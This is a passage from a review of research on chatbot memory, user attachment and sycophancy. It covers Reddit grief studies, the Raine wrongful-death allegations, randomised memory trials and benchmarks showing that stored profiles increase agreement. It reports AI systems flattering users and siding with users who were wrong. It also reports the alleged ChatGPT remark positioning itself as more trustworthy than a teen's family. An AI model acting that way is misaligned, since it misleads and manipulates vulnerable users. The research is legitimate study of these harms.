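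At least one such behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Evidence of harm appeared in 12 of the 114 conversations (10.5%). A single message was enough to count a whole conversation, and some conversations ran to thousands of messages, so the 63.2% figure is less alarming than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues treat isolated signs as weak evidence and recommend intervening only when they recur and compound. The donors came from a survey of 303 users, apparently the same survey as in *How AI Companionship Develops*, so the two studies are not independent.

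Replika has memory, and the paper describes current companions generally as drawing on earlier conversations and external memory, but it doesn't compare them with companions that forget. Among the 63 participants whose files had usable timestamps, the median history included two sessions and spanned about 2.4 hours. Unless those files left out earlier chats, the chatbot had at most a few hours of history with about half of these participants, which suggests that memory across sessions can't explain everything the paper found.

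### Grief when a companion changes

Users' attachment to a chatbot may be easier to see when an update disrupts it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, who used two software updates as natural experiments. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums devoted to Replika and ChatGPT, comparing the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after.

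In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. Some adult users took this as a romantic rejection. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder than its predecessor and less prone to flattery and excessive agreement. After these changes, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also increased. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts about such a loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

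The posts are not clinical assessments, and people who post on a forum about a chatbot are likely to be heavy users. De Freitas suspects that the reactions reflect both the people and the design of the apps. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, asked users directly. It found that active Replika users felt closer to the chatbot than to their best human friend and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology.

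As Boles describes them, both updates changed how the chatbot behaved, not what it had stored about its users. A Replika could presumably still have recalled a user's birthday while refusing to flirt. If users' attachment depended mainly on remembered facts, the updates should have done much less damage. The Decoder reports a similar pattern in a study of protests over the loss of GPT-4o. Many users tied their companion's identity to that particular model. Moving a companion's memories to Gemini would not have satisfied the user who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

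Memory may still be part of the continuity that people grieve for. The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss of Companion Artificial Intelligences* includes a Spanish study of Replika's Reddit community, in which wipes caused grief and helplessness, and users spoke of "losing a lifeline". It also includes interviews with 25 users in Norway, some of whom gave up on the relationship after updates or technical faults made the chatbot seem like someone else. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that no platform had a deliberate process for ending a relationship with a companion.

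Wiping a chatbot's memory of two years of conversations with Dennis might hurt him much as these updates hurt Replika's users. The Reddit study can't show whether the wipe would also make him less attached, because it recorded users' reactions only in the month after each change.

### The Raine family's allegations

The most serious claim about memory and attachment comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI by Matthew and Maria Raine, whose son Adam, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months had made it his closest confidant.

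The complaint alleges that OpenAI launched GPT-4o with features meant to create psychological dependency, including "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details". It also quotes ChatGPT telling Adam that his brother had met only the version of him that he let people see, then adding, "But me? I've seen it all". If the quotation is accurate, the chatbot presented its knowledge of him as a reason to trust it over his family. In Godoy's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (2025), a Reuters report, the parents say OpenAI knew that remembering past interactions would endanger vulnerable users without safeguards. A later suit, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), similarly alleges that GPT-4o gathered intimate data about its users and used it to keep them "hooked".

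Even if all these allegations were true, they would not separate the effect of memory from other causes. In their complaint, the Raines list memory alongside four other features: humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, a push to keep conversations going, and round-the-clock availability. They attribute the rise in Adam's use, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, to a February 2025 change to ChatGPT's safety instructions. The remedies Godoy lists are age checks, refusal of requests about self-harm methods, and warnings about dependency, none of which would limit what ChatGPT remembers.

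OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, it called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his recurring suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

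No verdict on these claims is expected soon. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported in February that a judge had agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and had paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' case among them. The coordinated proceeding is in San Francisco, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reported that families were still pursuing their cases there at the start of December.

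Researchers are turning to complaints like these because conversations with chatbots are otherwise hard to obtain. A team at Carnegie Mellon University is studying court documents to learn how such relationships escalate, according to *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026). The documents can show the order of events in a few extreme cases. But the plaintiffs' lawyers chose which passages to include in the complaints, and the complaints can't show how many people used the same features without being harmed.

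### Whether the bond is attachment

Many psychologists would object to calling any of this attachment. In attachment theory, which began as an account of infants and their carers, the word means more than fondness or frequent use. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) lists four functions that an attachment figure has to serve: people want to stay close to it, turn to it as a safe haven when they are distressed, rely on it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffer when separated from it.

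Dolan's PsyPost article of 2 December 2026 covers a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues. The team examined 12 original studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the evidence does not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They argue that involvement with these systems varies along a wide spectrum and that researchers often use one word for quite different experiences. In one of the studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. That is good evidence of companionship, but feeling supported is only part of what attachment theory requires.

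The review team's original search records did not survive, so they had to reconstruct the selection, and they don't present the 12 studies as exhaustive. The literature they covered ends in 2025, before the studies by Nguyen's and De Freitas's teams appeared. Those studies add some evidence on two of the four functions. Repeatedly seeking support from a companion resembles using it as a safe haven, and the Reddit posts seem to express distress at separation. Evidence that a companion acts as a secure base is harder to find. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI can bring "a sense of security and support that can make you more resilient", which is close to the meaning of "secure base", but posts about losing a chatbot can't show whether having one made people bolder.

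Other researchers disagree with Impram and Szabo about addiction. PsyPost reports that a University of British Columbia study, presented at a 2026 computing conference, found that users described symptoms matching the established criteria for behavioural addiction, including failed attempts to quit. According to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the chatbots' design could be partly to blame. But the most common pattern in the study was escape into roleplay, and emotional attachment was a separate pattern, so even strong evidence of addiction would not show that attachment, or the memory behind it, was usually the cause. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) gives memory a more direct role. It lists simulated "conversational continuity" among the qualities that may turn a tool into a relationship, but it is a viewpoint article and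 does not test this claim.

Part of the disagreement comes from the questionnaires. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales of dependence on AI may not separate emotional dependence from functional dependence, reliance on a tool because it is useful. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes research in which people felt "incomplete" when they could not reach an AI system, and notes that some researchers read this as a sign of a deeper emotional bond. The feeling could also reflect functional dependence, as when someone leaves their phone at home.

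The distinction matters especially for memory, because memory makes a chatbot more convenient as well as more familiar. Dennis might dread losing his chatbot because it asks after his daughter, or because he would hate to type in his shift pattern and everything else again. He would give the same answer in both cases if a questionnaire's only question was whether he would find the chatbot hard to do without.

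## Experiments comparing chatbots with and without memory

Two large trials have tested whether memory increases attachment by randomly assigning people to a chatbot with or without memory. In both, people noticed the memory, but it changed their feelings about the chatbot far less than would be expected if recall and disclosure reinforced each other. In a smaller experiment that varied what a chatbot promised about its memory, a promise to forget made some people more comfortable.

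### Four weeks of daily conversations

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the larger trial, a project of the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers recruited 2,026 adults, a sample representative of the UK census, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot with or without memory, one of five levels of warmth, and either emotional and personal topics or debates about UK policy. Of the 1,996 people who gave daily ratings, 999 used a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier chats, and 997 used one that started afresh each day.

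Warmth in this trial means relationship-seeking, which is behaviour that tries to build a bond with the user, such as joking, claiming feelings and showing a personal interest in them. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a paper on when AI companions should use their memories, cites an earlier month-long study by Bickmore and Picard, which found that deliberate relationship-building can affect how much people like and trust a program and want to keep using it.

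Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth by altering its internal calculations. The usual method is to give the chatbot written instructions, but users can override these by asking it to behave differently. As the model they used, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, processes a text q, each layer produces a long list of numbers. The researchers replaced one layer's list, A(q), with A(q) + λv. They obtained v by training on thousands of pairs of warm and cold replies. The multiplier λ controls the warmth, from −1 (the coldest) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (the warmest).

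In tests, asking models to be less friendly lowered warmth by about four points on a ten-point scale in those that relied on written instructions, but changed it by less than a quarter of a point in the altered model. When tested across a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used, the altered model was also far more sycophantic, meaning prone to agreement and flattery, at the warmer settings.

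To separate the effect of memory from everything else, the researchers fitted an equation of this form to people's repeated ratings:

Y<sub>it</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + f(λ<sub>i</sub>) + β<sub>1</sub>P<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>D<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>t + interactions + individual differences and error

Y<sub>it</sub> is person i's rating at time t, and f(λ) is a curve for the effect of warmth (λ). P records whether the chatbot had memory, and D records whether the topics were emotional or political. The interaction terms test whether the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, λ × P tests whether memory matters more in a warm chatbot, and P × t tests whether the effect of memory changes over the month. There is no P × D term, so the equation does not test whether memory matters more when people talk about emotional topics, where the loop should be strongest.

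Participants clearly noticed the memory, rating chatbots that had it 83.6 out of 100 for personalisation and those without it 33.0. The table compares the effects of warmth and memory on participants' opinions of the chatbot, in points on a 100-point scale. The warmth column compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

| Rating | Effect of warmth | Effect of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.40 | No significant effect |
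| Engaging | +5.44 | No significant effect |
| Helpful | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| More a friend than a tool | +14.48 | +2.98 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.01 | +4.53 |

Memory also had no significant effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). Neither did warmth.

The two effects that memory did have were on how people saw the chatbot and AI in general. A chatbot with memory seemed a little more like a friend, although people on average still regarded it as a tool, and AI in general seemed more conscious. That fits the earlier study of teenagers, for whom memory helped make a companion the same entity from one day to the next. But memory's effect on friendship was only about a fifth as large as that of warmth, and people who saw their chatbot as slightly more of a friend did not like it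 any better.

### Attachment in the same trial

Each week the researchers asked about four signs of attachment: sadness when the conversations ended, which they call separation distress; feeling understood by the chatbot; relying on it; and feeling comfortable telling it personal things. Warmth raised separation distress by 6.04 points, feeling understood by 10.34, reliance by 2.71 and comfort with disclosure by 2.47. Emotional topics had larger effects than warmth on reliance (8.61 points) and comfort with disclosure (6.66).

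The results for memory are weaker and more mixed. Kirk and colleagues conclude that memory "improved some markers of relational health over time" but had no effect on most measures. The trial therefore does not prove that memory has no effect on attachment, and an improvement that builds up over time is roughly what the loop would produce. But if memory were a main cause of attachment, it should have affected most of these measures, as warmth did.

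Some of the attachment in the trial developed whether or not the chatbot remembered its users. Participants' separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week on average across all versions of the chatbot, mostly because of the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Over the same month, their sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.70 points a week.

The researchers also measured what participants did at the end of the study. Participants learned that the servers would shut down and could either leave at once or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye to the chatbot. After a month of conversations, 43.9% said goodbye, compared with 28.0% in a parallel trial where people had talked to a chatbot only once. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so the comparison is suggestive at best, though it is consistent with the rise in separation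 distress.

Over the month, 23.4% of participants came to like the chatbot less but showed more distress at parting from it, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues compare to the early stages of dependency. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 20 who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and for every 12 when the warm chatbot also discusses emotional topics and the cold one sticks to politics. They did not set out to test whether memory adds to this risk, although companion apps typically combine memory with warmth and personal conversation.

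### Seeming personal without memory

People rated warm chatbots as more personalised than cold ones, by 8.93 points on average and by 13.2 points when the chatbot had no memory. Kirk and colleagues call this an illusion of personalisation.

Suppose Dennis complains about his early shifts to two chatbots, neither of which has any record of him. A cold one might reply with a list of tips for sleeping. A warm one might reply that a week of four o'clock starts would wear anybody out, and ask how he keeps going. Both replies are based only on what he has just typed, but the second sounds as if it were meant for him in particular. Either chatbot can also mention the shifts again later in the session, because they are still in the context window, and he may feel remembered.

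Kirk and colleagues suggest that the illusion may partly explain why memory had so little effect. If warmth alone makes a chatbot seem to know its user, real memory has less to add. But this can't be the whole explanation. Memory raised perceived personalisation by about 50 points, nearly four times as much as warmth did when the chatbot had no memory. If seeming personalised were the main reason people liked a chatbot or thought of it as a friend, memory should have had the larger effect on both. Warmth did, which suggests that it works mostly in some other way.

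The illusion is also a problem for studies based on users' own accounts of what memory does for them. Someone who says that a companion "really knows me" may be describing its tone. Several studies that seem to link memory to attachment rely on such accounts, and when an app is both warm and able to remember, users can't tell whether they are responding to its warmth or its memory.

### Five days of relationship advice

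Memory was a secondary factor in the Oxford trial, whereas *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, focused on personalisation. The researchers analysed results from 992 people who had talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The chatbot introduced a different topic each day, such as setting boundaries with someone who drains one's energy or planning a difficult conversation.

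The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. In the control group, the chatbot kept nothing between sessions. In the memory group, it received a running summary of the earlier sessions, which a language model updated at the end of each day. The researchers instructed the model to be detailed, for example by writing "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" instead of "likes fondue". In the survey group, the chatbot had no record of earlier conversations but received a description of the user based on a long questionnaire about personality, work, hobbies, values and major life events. Comparing the last two groups helps separate the effect of having information about someone from the effect of a shared past.

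People in both personalised groups noticed the difference. They rated the chatbot as much more personalised than the control group did, by 0.67 standard deviations with memory and 0.79 with the survey. (The paper calculates most of its effect sizes, including these if it followed its usual method, from the variation left after its statistical model has accounted for other factors. In measures repeated every day, this removes lasting differences between people and makes effects look larger than they would on the usual calculation.)

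Neither kind of personalisation made people feel closer to the chatbot. In the control group, closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points from the first day to the last. Averaged over the study, people in the memory group scored only 0.025 points higher than the control group. The paper's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.23 to +0.28 points for this difference, so the average effect of memory could be zero and is unlikely to be more than about half of the control group's rise over the five days. Closeness did not rise significantly faster with memory either.

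The same was true of most other outcomes. People in all three groups found the chatbot more competent and useful over time, at similar rates. Memory made no significant difference to how appropriate they found its replies, how friendly they found it, how much they regretted sharing information, or how intimate they judged their conversations to be. A caption in the paper suggests that memory made the chatbot less creepy, but the effect was not significant (p = 0.15).

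#### Disclosure and reliance

The most interesting result for the attachment claim is that people's disclosures about themselves increased faster in the memory group. The researchers used a computer analysis of the transcripts to count how often people revealed opinions, experiences, feelings and facts about themselves. The count rose by 0.156 per session in the control group and by 0.096 more than that in the memory group. Averaged over the study, it was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that just missed significance after correction (p = 0.052).

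Of all the steps in the loop, disclosing more to a chatbot that remembers has the least support, so even tentative evidence for it matters. People in the memory group did not report disclosing more, which shows why it helps to look at behaviour too. They may have failed to notice, or shared a larger number of trivial things. Counting disclosures doesn't distinguish a favourite film from a failing marriage, and Akbulut and colleagues say someone still needs to examine how sensitive the disclosures were.

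Another test measured reliance. The chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants chose which to accept, believing that part of their bonus depended on picking plausible ones. People in the memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions than the control group did (p = 0.027), but no more of the impossible ones. If that effect is real, memory made people more willing to accept reasonable ideas without making them more gullible.

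Both of these positive results come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers did not correct for the number of tests in the study. With dozens of comparisons, a few should fall below p = 0.05 by chance. The two results are better treated as hypotheses to test in another trial than as established effects.

#### An effect that came before the memories

After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined than the control group to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the survey group. This was one of the larger differences in the trial. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that appears to know a user before any rapport develops may feel presumptuous and make people resist it.

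That could be true of the survey group but not of the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers point out in a footnote that the two personalised chatbots had the same instructions on how to tailor their replies, and that these instructions may account for the difference. These included an instruction to make "very few" responses generic. As printed in the paper, they also included instructions to match the user's tone and avoid escalating emotions, which the control instructions did not. However, the researchers say they adjusted the instructions for every group after a pilot study showed the chatbot stirring up people's feelings.

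The memory and control conditions therefore also differed in their instructions, which makes some of the other differences between the groups hard to interpret. By the end of the study, participants overall had become more accepting of people seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots. But the memory group endorsed seeking advice and care less than the control group did, which might be because of the memory or the instructions.

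The effect on human relationships calls for similar caution. After five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while the survey group's comfort with friends and experts held steady. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that remembers yesterday's conversation resembles a human confidant and so replaces one more easily, while a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire is recognisably a machine. But the decline also appeared in the control group, whose chatbot remembered nothing, so memory can't be necessary for it.

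#### How the two trials compare

Kirk and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues both found that users easily noticed a chatbot's memory, but that it had little or no effect on how much they liked the chatbot. Their agreement on this main point is more convincing because the trials differed in model, topics and length, and because one compared memory with a questionnaire and the other with different levels of warmth.

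The two trials differ more on the effects of repeated use. In the DeepMind trial, closeness and perceived usefulness rose over five days. Over four weeks in the Oxford trial, helpfulness ratings stayed level and participants felt less understood. Both results could hold if people warm to a new chatbot in the first week and then tire of it, but the trials also asked different questions about different models.

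The trials also measured different judgements about friendship, which explains their apparent disagreement. Memory made people in the Oxford trial see their chatbot as slightly more of a friend, whereas in the DeepMind trial it did not affect whether people thought it acceptable to seek friendship from chatbots. A parent could come to see their own chatbot as a friend and still object to their child seeking friendship from one.

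### A stranger or a companion

In both trials, the chatbot used information from earlier sessions to shape its replies. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) tested the effect of telling people whether a chatbot would remember them. They recruited 127 people in the United States for two sessions about a day apart, and the median conversation lasted about three minutes.

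For 63 participants, the chatbot introduced itself as a "friendly stranger" that would not remember what they shared and so would not judge them. For the other 64, it introduced itself as a "friendly companion" that would remember and get to know them better. Both chatbots asked the same scripted questions, and a language model wrote only the short acknowledgements of people's answers. Each participant had one session about loneliness and relationships and another about light subjects like music, sport and cooking. Half had the emotional session first.

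When people discussed loneliness first, they were more comfortable opening up to the stranger, which scored 5.96 on a seven-point scale against 5.20 for the companion. When they discussed it second, after a chat about hobbies, the difference disappeared. One participant explained the appeal of the stranger: "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info." Others compared the chat to writing a diary. Some people who met the companion found its early questions about loneliness intrusive, or worried about where their answers would end up.

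The companion did better than the stranger when the light topics came first. After the light session, people's wish to continue using the companion averaged 5.48, compared with 4.43 for the stranger. After the emotional session the next day, the averages were 5.24 and 4.27, and people also enjoyed talking to the companion more. Several said that starting with easy subjects helped them open up later. The companion had no such advantage over the stranger when loneliness came first.

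This order, with safe facts before intimate ones, follows social penetration theory. It suggests that memory helps or hinders disclosure depending on how well people already know the chatbot. But the main differences in comfort and in the wish to continue appeared in the first session, when neither chatbot had anything to remember. A promise about the future caused them, along with the words "stranger" and "companion", which carry their own associations.

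Besides their introductions, the two versions differed in what they showed people in the second session. The companion's screen had the previous day's conversation above the new one, while the stranger's screen was blank. People could see that the companion had kept their words, though it did not use them in its questions. The stranger's promise was not entirely true, because the researchers logged what people typed to both chatbots, for debugging and to count words, but they did not read the messages.

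These results need repeating, because the study had only about 30 people for each combination of chatbot and topic order and compared several outcomes. Greater comfort did not clearly lead to greater disclosure. People wrote somewhat more to the stranger (84 words against 71), but the difference was not significant, and Cox and colleagues did not examine what people revealed.

Still, the experiment supports the idea that forgetting can make a chatbot easier to confide in, as with a stranger on a train. The DeepMind trial suggests the opposite, since people there may have disclosed more to a chatbot with memory, possibly because it was instructed not to mention the summary it had received. People may be more guarded when a chatbot says it will remember everything than when it uses what they said yesterday without saying so, in which case those who think least about the record will disclose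 the most.

Cox and colleagues describe two earlier studies of chatbots with memory. In one, by a team that also included Cox, a chatbot that explicitly referred to things people had said in past sessions was more engaging but raised privacy concerns. In the other, by Jo and colleagues, long-term memory could make a public-health chatbot feel more familiar and encourage people to share, but it also made them more worried about privacy.

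### What the null results leave open

A null result can rule out large effects more easily than small ones. In the Oxford trial, the estimate of memory's effect on seeing the chatbot as a friend had a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and other comparisons that split the same people into halves had similar margins. The trial would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as that of warmth on separation distress, about 6 points, but could easily have missed one of 1 or 2 points.

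An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose memory raised separation distress by 20 points in one person out of 20 and had no effect on the rest. The average would rise by only 1 point, well within the margin of error, even though the people affected would have a serious problem. In the Oxford sample, about 80 people (4%) had been using AI for company or emotional support every day before the trial, which leaves some 40 with each kind of memory. Kirk and colleagues checked whether certain groups, including lonelier people, responded more strongly to the combination of warmth and emotional topics and found no such differences, but they did not run the same check for memory.

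Another limitation is that the trials were short. Daily conversations totalled at most about three and a half hours in the Oxford trial and less than two in the DeepMind trial. Dennis could spend that long talking to a chatbot in a week. If the loop works by building up a shared history, its effects should be smallest at the beginning. Trials this short also can't include an anniversary or the outcome of an operation that a user mentioned months earlier.

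The trials also did not test memory at its most noticeable. The DeepMind chatbot had to open each session with a neutral statement of the day's topic, without referring to anything earlier. It was then supposed to use what it had learned without drawing attention to it, for example by recommending the library as a quiet place to study instead of telling users that they like quiet places. These instructions excluded the kind of remark that is supposed to start the loop, such as asking how a user's knee operation went. Both trials relied on summaries, which lose detail, and the DeepMind chatbot had instructions not to guess at anything users had not told it. Products that infer traits or search old transcripts might affect people differently.

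These trials also provide little evidence on whether a shared history makes a chatbot harder to leave, as the loop predicts, because the researchers paid participants to return. In the DeepMind trial, just under 10% of those who started dropped out, at similar rates in all three groups. Guingrich and Graziano followed up their participants four weeks after their trial of Replika ended. Of the 65 chatbot users who replied, 14 had used it again and only 6 were still using it, whereas 40 of the 65 people who had played word games had kept playing. Few of the recruits kept using Replika even though it has memory, but people who seek out a companion themselves may be quite different.

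These experiments make it less likely that memory alone has a large effect on the average person's attachment to a chatbot within a month. They provide almost no evidence on the removal claim, because none of them took memory away from people who had grown used to it. Someone who has just lost a chatbot that remembered them is in a different position from someone who never had one.

The designs may also have blocked one of the ways memory works. In the Oxford trial, the researchers fixed the chatbot's warmth, which left memory little room to alter it. In an ordinary product, a record of someone's opinions and worries could change how the chatbot treats that person as well as what it can recall. Akbulut and colleagues themselves suggest that a chatbot with information about a user's worldview can more easily give advice that agrees with it.

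## How stored profiles make chatbots more agreeable

The best-studied effect of giving a chatbot a record of a user's opinions is that its replies become more sycophantic. Sycophancy includes flattering users, mirroring their views and agreeing with them too readily.

Some agreement is appropriate. If Dennis's profile says he hates hills, a chatbot is right to recommend a flat walk. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where a reply endorses something it should correct, qualify or resist.

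### One question, with and without a profile

Suppose Dennis asks whether astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from space with the naked eye. If the chatbot has no profile of him, the model receives little more than the question. A good reply is that they generally can't, because the wall is narrow and about the same colour as the land around it.

Now suppose his profile includes this entry: "Dennis is certain that astronauts can see the Great Wall. He learned it at school and taught it to his daughter." The program pastes the entry above the same question. The model calculates p<sub>θ</sub>(y | profile, question) instead of p<sub>θ</sub>(y | question), and replies that begin with "yes" may become more likely. A sycophantic reply would confirm what he learned at school. A mildly sycophantic one would say that it depends on the weather and on where space begins. A good personalised reply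 would say that many people learned this at school, then explain why it is wrong.

Dennis did not mention his belief when he asked the question, and he may have stated it months earlier. The example is adapted from *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models on factual questions with and without a remembered remark that pointed to a wrong answer. All three were less accurate with the remark. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell the most, from 56.1% to 40.2%, while the share of its answers that matched the misleading remark rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

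One possible reason is that models give stored memories too much weight. *OP-Bench* measured attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the text contributes to the next word. After adjusting for length, it found that models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. This is consistent with the explanation but does not prove that the memories caused the errors.

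### Whether training rewards agreement

Training may explain some of this behaviour. After a model has learned to predict text, companies usually have people compare replies to the same message and choose the best, then train the model to produce more replies like the chosen ones. If these reviewers favour replies that agree with them, the model becomes more agreeable, and a stored profile then gives it more of the user's opinions to agree with.

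The evidence that reviewers favour agreement is weaker than this account suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human judgements. In one built by Anthropic, the chosen reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which drew reviewers from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

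The results differed most when users made unsound moral claims, where agreement would do harm. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment reviewers slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Whether people reward sycophancy therefore seems to depend on whom the company asks and how.

Companies also use language models as judges in training, with written criteria for a good reply. The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write criteria for them. The criteria for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained to satisfy such criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. That difference is modest for values chosen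 to encourage agreement, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

### Two weeks of students' conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) has the most realistic record of users of any study. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a language model. They sent an average of 90 messages each, and the average history, including replies, was about 34,000 tokens.

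The researchers then tested whether these histories made models more likely to take a user's side. They took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only cases where the forum had decided they did. They rewrote each one so that any student might have asked about it, ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Five models answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, or with a memory profile that a language model had condensed from that history. The models also answered after unrelated conversations of the same length.

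GPT-4o classified a reply as sycophantic only if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Its classifications matched the majority verdict of three human judges 81.5% of the time. The table gives each model's sycophancy rate with no context and the estimated percentage-point change with each kind of record.

| Model | No context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
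|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

On these estimates, Gemini would side with the user in about three cases out of ten without a profile and between seven and eight with one. The result for GPT 5.1 shows that the effect is not inevitable. As the first column shows, though, every model sided with a user in the wrong in at least 30% of cases even without any information about that user.

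The profiles raised agreement even though the conflicts were not the students' own. In the two models the researchers checked, agreement also did not depend significantly on how well the model understood a student's personality. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise the reply, which came with the profile but not with the raw chat history, may have had more influence than the information about the user. They could not test the memory features in commercial chatbots, which may use different instructions and build profiles differently.

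#### Mirroring political views

Jain and colleagues tested whether chatbots describe the world as the user sees it, which is different from agreeing that the user behaved well. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain a policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, including abortion, immigration and taxes. Students compared explanations written with and without their chat history and rated on a four-point scale how closely each matched their own politics.

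On average, having the history made no significant difference. But the explanations matched students' views more closely when the model could work out those views. The researchers asked each model to describe the student's politics, and the student rated the description's accuracy. Agreement was between a quarter and half a point higher when the description was very accurate than when the model made no guess.

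Unlike agreement in personal conflicts, this kind of mirroring therefore seems to require information that many chat histories do not contain. This part of the study did not test memory profiles, but if a profile stated someone's politics outright, the model would not have to infer them.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. When they reversed the preference stated in an invented user's profile, 94.8% of the model's responses reversed too. This is a good test because everything else about the user stayed the same.

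### Separating the profile from a long conversation

A long history gives a chatbot more text to process as well as more information about the user, and the extra text could itself affect its replies. In Jain and colleagues' study, general conversations about facts and writing, with nothing about the student in them, raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. In GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, the student's real history had a similar effect, so having any long conversation in the context window may explain much of what looks like personalisation. The Llama figures are less reliable because the model produced gibberish with many of the long contexts, and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

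Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the two causes more thoroughly. They wrote 3,298 messages from particular invented users, designed to invite inappropriate agreement, then tested 14 models with different combinations of profile and conversation. The changes below are in percentage points, compared with giving the model no personal context.

| What the model received before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
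|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the same user | +6.97 |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding questions | −1.45 |
| Personal conversation, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile, then the maths, science and coding questions | +2.42 |
| Profile, then a conversation with the same user | +3.53 |

A short profile of the user increased agreement the most, while a long technical conversation alone slightly reduced it, so length can't explain the profile's effect. Personal conversation raised agreement even when it came from a different user, so sociable conversation may have some effect regardless of who takes part. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message, perhaps because models give more weight to nearby text.

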